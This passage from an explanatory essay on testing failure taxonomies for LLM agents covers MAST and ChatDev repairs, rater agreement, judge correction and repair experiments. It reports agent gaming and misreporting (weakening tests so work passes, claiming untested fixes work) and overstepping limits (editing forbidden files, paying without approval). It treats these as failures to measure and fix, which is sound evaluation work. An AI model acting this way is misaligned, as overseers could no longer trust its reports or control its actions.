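Cemri and colleagues also changed the systems they had studied. ChatDev originally completed 25.0% of 32 programming tasks. They rewrote the agents' prompts so that only senior agents could end a conversation, and told the agents that check the work to look for unusual cases. The success rate rose by 9.4 percentage points. In a separate version, the workflow repeated until the agent acting as chief technology officer confirmed that the reviews had been satisfied, or it reached a maximum number of rounds. The success rate was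 15.6 points higher than the original.

| Version of ChatDev | Tasks completed, of 32 | Success rate | Success on HumanEval, a second coding test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 25.0% | 89.6% |
| Rewritten prompts | 11 | 34.4% | 90.3% |
| Repeating workflow | 13 | 40.6% | 91.5% |

The paper's main text attributes the 15.6-point gain to an added step that checks the high-level objective. But the repeating workflow described in the appendix also gives the agents more chances to revise their work. The gain could therefore come from better checking, more attempts or both.

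The samples are also too small to rule out luck. At best, the workflow gained five tasks and lost none. If it had no effect, each of the five would have been equally likely to switch in either direction, and the chance of all five switching the same way would be 1 in 16, or about 6%. For the three extra tasks from the new prompts, the chance would be 1 in 4.

Cemri and colleagues tested similar changes on AG2, using 200 mathematics exercises and repeating the experiment six times. A prompt with clearer instructions and a verification section raised GPT-4's accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75%. Dividing the work among a problem solver, a coder and a verifier raised it only to 85.50%, an increase that could easily be due to chance. With GPT-4o, the two changes raised accuracy by 4.75 and 4.58 points. A repair matched to a failure category may therefore work with one model and do little with another.

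These results support the claim that changing a system's design can improve it even when the model stays the same. They don't show that MAST helped anyone choose the changes. Cemri and colleagues had read the traces closely and seen agents end conversations too early, so they might have made the same changes without the taxonomy. They didn't compare their work with that of engineers who lacked it. To do so, researchers could give similar engineers the same traces and the same amount of time, and have only some of them use MAST.

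Jha and colleagues' redesign leaves the same question open. They moved record-keeping and the order of investigation out of the language model and into ordinary software. Their main score, which counts only diagnoses that an agent reaches in most of its repeated runs, rose sevenfold on average. They argue that the new design eliminates system design and verification failures, which they say made up over two-thirds of the failures they observed. But the shares they give, 44.2% and 23.5%, are the ones Cemri and colleagues had published for other systems. The sevenfold gain is good evidence that the redesign helped, but those shares don't show which failures it removed.

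Rerunning a failed task from a changed step can also show that the change works, but not that a taxonomy helped someone find it. Wu and colleagues came closer to isolating the value of the labels by shuffling them in their mathematics experiment. But the labels only helped choose which critiques to show a model, a much narrower decision than how to redesign an agent.

### Why the most common failure may not come first

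Even an accurate count doesn't show how much harm each failure does, how much of that harm a repair would prevent, or what the repair would cost. The refund company might estimate these as follows.

| Failure | Runs per month | Average loss per run | Share prevented by the repair | Monthly saving | Cost of the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a lookup | 300 | $0.50 | 80% | $120 | $4,000 |
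| Pays without approval | 25 | $60 | 95% | $1,425 | $500 |
| Pays twice | 12 | $150 | 90% | $1,620 | $2,000 |

Repeated lookups are by far the most common failure, but fixing them would take almost three years to pay for itself. Double payments cause the largest total loss. The company should still start by building the approval check, because it would recover its cost in about 11 days. If the budget is small, the company should fix double payments next and perhaps leave the repeated lookups unfixed.

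The share of failures that a repair would prevent is usually the hardest number to obtain. Shappell's planners scored effectiveness instead. This is quick, but it makes it easy to treat a point for acceptability as equal to a point for effectiveness, so a popular remedy that doesn't work could score quite well. The company could get a better estimate by trying the repair on some of its traffic and comparing the failure rates with and without it.

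Average losses are also unreliable for rare, severe failures. If one unapproved payment in a thousand goes to a fraudster who takes $50,000, fraud adds $50 to the average loss per unapproved payment. A company with 25 unapproved payments a month could easily go three years without seeing a fraudulent one. Its estimate of the average loss would then be too low, however carefully its raters had counted.

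ChatDev's repairs also show that a category's frequency can be a poor guide to where to intervene. Cemri and colleagues use the category "disobey role specification" to illustrate the change that gave senior agents the final say. That category accounts for only 1.5% of the failures in MAST's data, so a developer who began with the most common categories would have reached it near the end.

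## A worked design for testing a failure taxonomy

Few taxonomies get a thorough test. Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues (2021), in *An Update for Taxonomy Designers*, reviewed 164 articles on taxonomies from information systems, the study of how organisations use computing. Only 56 (34%) included an evaluation. The most common method was to illustrate the taxonomy with real examples. This shows that the taxonomy can describe some cases, but not that other people would apply it the same way.

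Kundisch and colleagues recommend setting the purpose, users, method and pass mark in advance. They also advise testing on new cases where possible, with people who did not build the taxonomy. In *Introducing an Evaluation Method for Taxonomies*, Kaplan, Kühn and colleagues (2022) propose checking the structure first, then whether people can apply the categories, and then whether the taxonomy serves its purpose. This order saves money because the last check is usually the most expensive.

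The example below applies this advice and uses invented numbers. A software company runs a coding agent about 6,000 times a month to fix bugs and add small features. Its engineers have read failed runs and built a taxonomy with 12 categories.

### Starting from the decision

The company can make two of five proposed repairs next quarter and wants monthly failure counts to help it choose. One repair would stop the agent from editing test files, because the agent sometimes weakens a test instead of fixing the code. The company thinks this repair is worth making if the agent weakens tests in more than 3% of runs. An estimate of 5%, give or take four points, would be too imprecise because that range includes 3%.

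Before anyone reads a trace, the company sets two pass marks. Agreement on positive cases must reach 70% in each category, with the lower end of the interval above 60%, so that an engineer who opens a trace will usually agree with a colleague's label. Coverage must reach 90%.

The company then freezes the codebook and the LLM judge's model version and prompt. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) warns against adjusting a judge, even informally, on the traces that will later be used to test it.

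### How many traces to read

The testers draw 300 runs at random from last month, when the builders had already finished. The agent's changes passed the project's tests in 186 runs and failed them in 114. The testers also draw 100 runs from a second coding agent that the builders never studied.

A category with a 5% base rate will appear in about 15 of the 300 traces. If the judge finds 12 of those 15, its recall is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from about 55% to 93%. Monti, Ambrogi and Sardanelli (2024), in *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance*, give a formula for the number of cases needed:

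*n* = 1.96² × *S*(1 − *S*) / (*E*² × *P*)

*S* is the expected recall, *E* the margin of error and *P* the base rate. For a recall of 80%, a margin of ten points and a base rate of 5%, *n* is about 1,230 traces. A stricter rule of thumb in *Sample Size and Decision Rules*, ATLAS.ti's guide for users of its coding software, requires enough cases to produce five agreements on each code by chance. Two raters who each mark 5% of traces would agree by chance on 0.25% of them, so they would need 2,000 traces.

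A sample large enough to estimate agreement across the whole taxonomy can still contain too few cases of a rare category. *Inter-rater agreement of CDC criteria and ASEPSIS score*, a study of infections after caesarean sections, calculated that three raters needed to assess 102 patients to estimate an overall kappa. About 1% of patients were expected to have the most serious kind of infection, so the sample would include only about one such patient.

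The company uses targeted sampling to get more examples without reading thousands of traces. The judge labels all 6,000 runs and flags 400 for a weakened test, including 20 in the random sample. The testers add 80 more flagged runs, chosen at random.

| | Runs in the month | Runs read | Weakened a test | Estimated monthly total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the judge | 400 | 100 | 60 | 240 |
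| Not flagged | 5,600 | 280 | 3 | 60 |
| Total | 6,000 | 380 | 63 | 300 |

The testers now have 63 examples instead of 15, but they have to reweight them because they read a larger share of the flagged runs than of the unflagged ones. Without weights, 63 of 380 would put the base rate at 17%. Each flagged run they read represents four runs and each unflagged one represents 20, so the weighted estimate is 300 of 6,000, or 5%. The extra 80 traces narrow the interval from about 3–8% to about 4–6%, which is enough to support protecting the test files.

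Reweighting also lowers the judge's estimated recall. The judge flagged 60 of the 63 examples, or 95%, but its estimated recall over the month is 240 / 300, or 80%. That estimate depends heavily on the three unflagged examples. If the testers had found six unflagged examples instead of three, it would have been 67%.

The company could also refine the sample by having people read more cases where the judge is less reliable. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) gives an example in which the judge predicts human ratings well for half of 1,000 cases and poorly for the rest. Reading 33 cases from the first group and 61 from the second gives the same precision as 200 human ratings without the judge. By Kim's formula, reading both groups at the same rate would take about 101 ratings, only about seven more, so a small team can ignore this refinement.

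### Describing first, labelling second

Three engineers who will use the monthly counts, and who did not help build the taxonomy, read all the traces. They describe each failure in their own words before seeing the categories. They then receive the codebook and label the traces independently, using as many categories as apply.

The raters find a failure in 150 of the 300 random traces, including 36 where the agent's change passed the tests. The table gives their agreement on positive cases, combined over the three pairs.

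| Category | Traces marked by at least two raters | Agreement on positive cases (95% interval) | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses a related change | 60 | 82% (76–88%) | Keep |
| Introduces a logic error | 42 | 79% (71–87%) | Keep |
| Misunderstands the request | 29 | 77% (67–86%) | Keep |
| Environment fault | 28 | 93% (87–99%) | Split |
| Breaks a working feature | 27 | 85% (77–93%) | Keep |
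| Misunderstands the codebase | 24 | 40% (29–51%) | Rewrite |
| Stops early | 22 | 53% (40–65%) | Merge |
| Repeats a failed command | 21 | 60% (47–73%) | Retrain one rater |
| Skips a planned step | 19 | 49% (36–63%) | Merge |
| Weakens a test | 15 | 82% (70–94%) | Keep |
| Claims an untested fix works | 13 | 48% (32–64%) | Collect other evidence |
| Edits a forbidden file | 0 | – | Keep for now |

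Percentage agreement averages about 95% across the 12 categories, so reporting only the average would hide the five that failed. Raters agreed equally well on missed changes and weakened tests, but the interval for weakened tests is twice as wide because there were a quarter as many examples.

### What to do about a bad result

The company should **merge** two categories when raters confuse them and both lead to the same repair. In 21 traces, the three raters split between "stops early" and "skips a planned step". Treating the two as one category raises agreement to 87%, and a checklist that the agent must complete before finishing would address both. If they needed different repairs, the company should write a boundary rule instead.

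*VibeMemBench* (2026), a test of memory systems for coding agents, shows how a finding can hold for merged categories even when raters disagree about the separate ones. A script and two LLM judges sorted 231 failures by stage, and agreement between them was low, with kappas of 0.24 to 0.35. Much of the disagreement was about whether the system had ranked the right memory too low or supplied it in a poor form. But all three put 62% to 81% of failures in these two categories combined.

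A category needs **rewriting** when raters confuse it with several others rather than with one in particular. With "misunderstands the codebase", for example, raters have to guess what the agent understood, so a better definition would be "calls a function that does not exist, or duplicates one that does", which they can check. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that two raters agreed on 29 of 30 cases, and attributes this to categories defined by concrete, observable behaviour. That explanation is plausible, but the study did not test vaguer definitions for comparison.

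The company should **retrain** a rater who disagrees with the others when the others agree among themselves. For repeated commands, two engineers agreed on 88% of positive cases, but the third agreed with them on only about half. The third had also marked sensible retries after a network fault. Before retraining the third engineer, the company should check that the codebook excludes such retries. If it doesn't, that engineer may have read it correctly.

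Raters need **other evidence** when the trace lacks the answer. The company's logs cut off long test results, so raters often couldn't tell whether the agent had run the tests it mentioned. Saving the full output would help, but a better definition would not.

**Splitting** a category makes sense when raters agree on it but its cases need different repairs. The engineers' descriptions show that some environment faults came from expired passwords and others from missing software packages, and different teams maintain the two.

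Kaplan and colleagues treat a category with no cases as a sign that it may be unnecessary or that the sample lacks variety. Here the sample may be the reason, because forbidden edits could occur in up to about 1% of runs, or 60 a month, and still plausibly be absent from 300 random traces. A single forbidden edit could be serious, so the company keeps the category and searches the logs for examples.

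Kaplan and colleagues advise re-evaluating the whole taxonomy after any change, which is the safest course because a new boundary can affect neighbouring categories. A reasonable compromise is to retest the changed categories and their neighbours on 100 new traces. The 87% for the merged category should not count as a pass, because it comes from the same traces that led to the merger.

### Estimating coverage

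A fourth engineer compares the free descriptions of the main failure in each of the 150 traces with the original 12 categories. The categories adequately describe 144 of these failures, so coverage is 96%. The 95% interval for the uncovered share is about 2% to 8%, which meets the pass mark.

In four of the six cases that no category covered, the agent added an outside software package that nobody requested. The company adds a category for this and records the remaining two cases under "other" with their descriptions, so that a later Good–Turing estimate can include them.

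Even if the taxonomy had covered all 150 failures, the upper 95% bound on the uncovered share would have been about 2%, since 0.98<sup>150</sup> is about 5%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to research on the harms of treatments, gives 3 / *n* as a shortcut for this bound when the sample is larger than 30.

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, applies the same rule to subgroups. If the company's taxonomy covered all 36 failures from runs that passed their tests, the upper bound on the share of uncovered failures in that subgroup would still be about 8%.

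The second agent produces 50 failures, and the categories do not cover six of them. Coverage is therefore 88%, below the pass mark, with an interval of about 76% to 94%. The company can use the taxonomy for its main agent but should not yet use it to compare the two agents.

### Checking the LLM judge

The judge should be checked separately on each category, against the label that at least two of the three engineers chose, because a high overall score can come almost entirely from easier labels. In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), a judge agreed with people on about 94% of 15,610 labels, but only 50 of those labels were diagnoses of failure. If the judge had got all 50 wrong, overall agreement would have fallen by at most 0.3 points.

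Accuracy can also favour the worse judge when positives are rare. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could find the 5.5% of items in a grammar test that were doubtful. A panel of models was 95% accurate but found 11% of the doubtful items, while a single person was 87% accurate and found 47%.

The company's judge finds 51 of the 60 missed changes and raises nine false alarms, so it can help count them. It finds only ten of the 29 misunderstood requests, so people should keep counting those. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found a similar split on 200 cases from coding agents. Judges agreed well with people on whether an agent had damaged its environment, but struggled to tell whether it had followed instructions, which required tracking everything it did through a long log.

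The company should also correct the judge's counts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use this formula:

true rate = (*f* + *q*<sub>0</sub> − 1) / (*q*<sub>0</sub> + *q*<sub>1</sub> − 1)

Here *f* is the share of runs the judge flags, *q*<sub>1</sub> is the judge's recall, and *q*<sub>0</sub> is the share of negative runs it leaves unflagged. For weakened tests, *q*<sub>1</sub> is 0.80. The judge wrongly flagged about 160 of 5,700 negative runs, so *q*<sub>0</sub> is 0.972.

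Suppose the judge flags 300 runs next month instead of 400. The raw count falls by a quarter, but the corrected rate falls from 5.0% to 2.8%, or by more than 40%, because many of the flags in both months were false alarms. This assumes the judge's error rates stay the same.

For a rare category, the correction depends mostly on false alarms. If *q*<sub>0</sub> were one point lower, the first month's estimate would fall from 5.0% to about 3.7%. If recall were ten points lower, the estimate would rise only to 5.7%. The testers therefore need many negative cases to estimate the rate, as well as positive ones to learn what the judge misses.

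Arawjo recommends collecting at least 30 human labels for each condition in a comparison and applying a correction even when agreement looks excellent. In one simulated setting, a judge with a kappa of 0.81 produced false findings about 37% of the time, although the nominal rate was 5%.

### Testing the repairs

The company next checks whether the labels help it choose repairs that work. It takes 30 failed runs labelled "misses a related change" and restarts each one from the labelled step 30 times. It changes nothing in ten of the restarts, tells the agent to search for other uses of the code it changed in another ten, and gives the agent advice meant for another category, to reread the request, in the last ten. The success rates are 18%, 52% and 24%, respectively.

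The matching advice did better than the other advice in 22 runs, worse in five, and the same in three. A split at least this uneven would happen by luck about once in 700 tries. If both kinds of advice had worked equally well, the label would not have helped the company choose between them.

A harder test is whether engineers choose better repairs with the taxonomy than without it. Kundisch and colleagues quote an influential 2013 paper on building taxonomies, which could say only that "a taxonomy is useful if others use it". People can use a taxonomy that misleads them, so use alone doesn't show that it is useful.

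The company randomly divides 12 engineers into two groups and gives each engineer the same 60 traces, the same repair budget and two days. Only one group gets the taxonomy and its counts. Each engineer designs one repair, and the company tries each repair on 500 randomly assigned tasks, using tests that the agent can't edit.

The repairs reduce the failure rate by an average of six points in the group with the taxonomy and four points in the group without it. If results within each group have a standard deviation of three points, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 6. The company would need about 36 engineers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point difference.

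Most companies can't run that experiment, but they can ask engineers to rank the proposed repairs before and after seeing the counts. If the rankings stay the same, the taxonomy has not changed the decision. If a different repair moves to the top, the company can test the old and new top choices directly. With 3,000 tasks for each, it could estimate the difference in failure rates to within about 2.5 percentage points.

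### What a small team can leave out

The annotators in *AgentRx* needed at least 20 minutes for a typical run. At that speed, each of the three engineers would need at least 160 hours to read 480 traces.

| Step left out | Hours saved | What the team loses |
|---|---|---|
| Third rater | 160 | It can't easily tell an unusual rater from an unclear definition |
| Second agent | 100 | It has no evidence that the taxonomy works elsewhere |
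| Extra flagged traces | 80 | Its estimates for that rare category stay imprecise |
| Experiment with 12 engineers | 192, plus building the repairs | It has no direct evidence that the taxonomy improves decisions |

A team with about 70 hours could have two outsiders read 100 random traces. If half the traces contained a failure and the categories covered every one, the upper bound on the share of failures the categories miss would be about 6%. A category that occurs in 5% of traces would have only about five examples, so the team should report agreement between the readers only for common categories. Even *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), with 200 human-checked responses, had too few examples in most categories to estimate each one separately.

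Replacing the second human rater with language models is cheaper, but it defeats the main purpose of the test. *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used a panel of four models as its second rater, and the panel matched the first rater's category for 15 of 18 defects. The study rightly says that this is no substitute for agreement between people. A small team should still freeze the codebook, use outside raters and collect free descriptions, because these steps require few resources.

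### When to test again

Kundisch and colleagues advise checking whether the things a taxonomy classifies have changed since its builders studied them. For a coding agent, a new model, tool or permission is a good reason to check.

After such a change, the company can read new runs until it has 50 failures. If the taxonomy didn't cover 4% of failures in the last full test, the company should expect about two uncovered failures among the 50. If coverage had not changed, five or more would occur only about 5% of the time, so the company should run a full retest if it finds that many. A better model may fail less often, so the company may have to read more runs to find 50 failures.

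The company also needs to check the judge against human labels. If only the judge's model changes, the company can run the new version on traces that people have already labelled, provided nobody used those traces to tune the judge. If the coding agent changes, people have to label new traces, because the judge may make different errors on the new agent's work.

When the codebook changes, the raters should label one month's sample under both the old and new versions, so the company can tell how much of any change in the counts comes from the new definitions.
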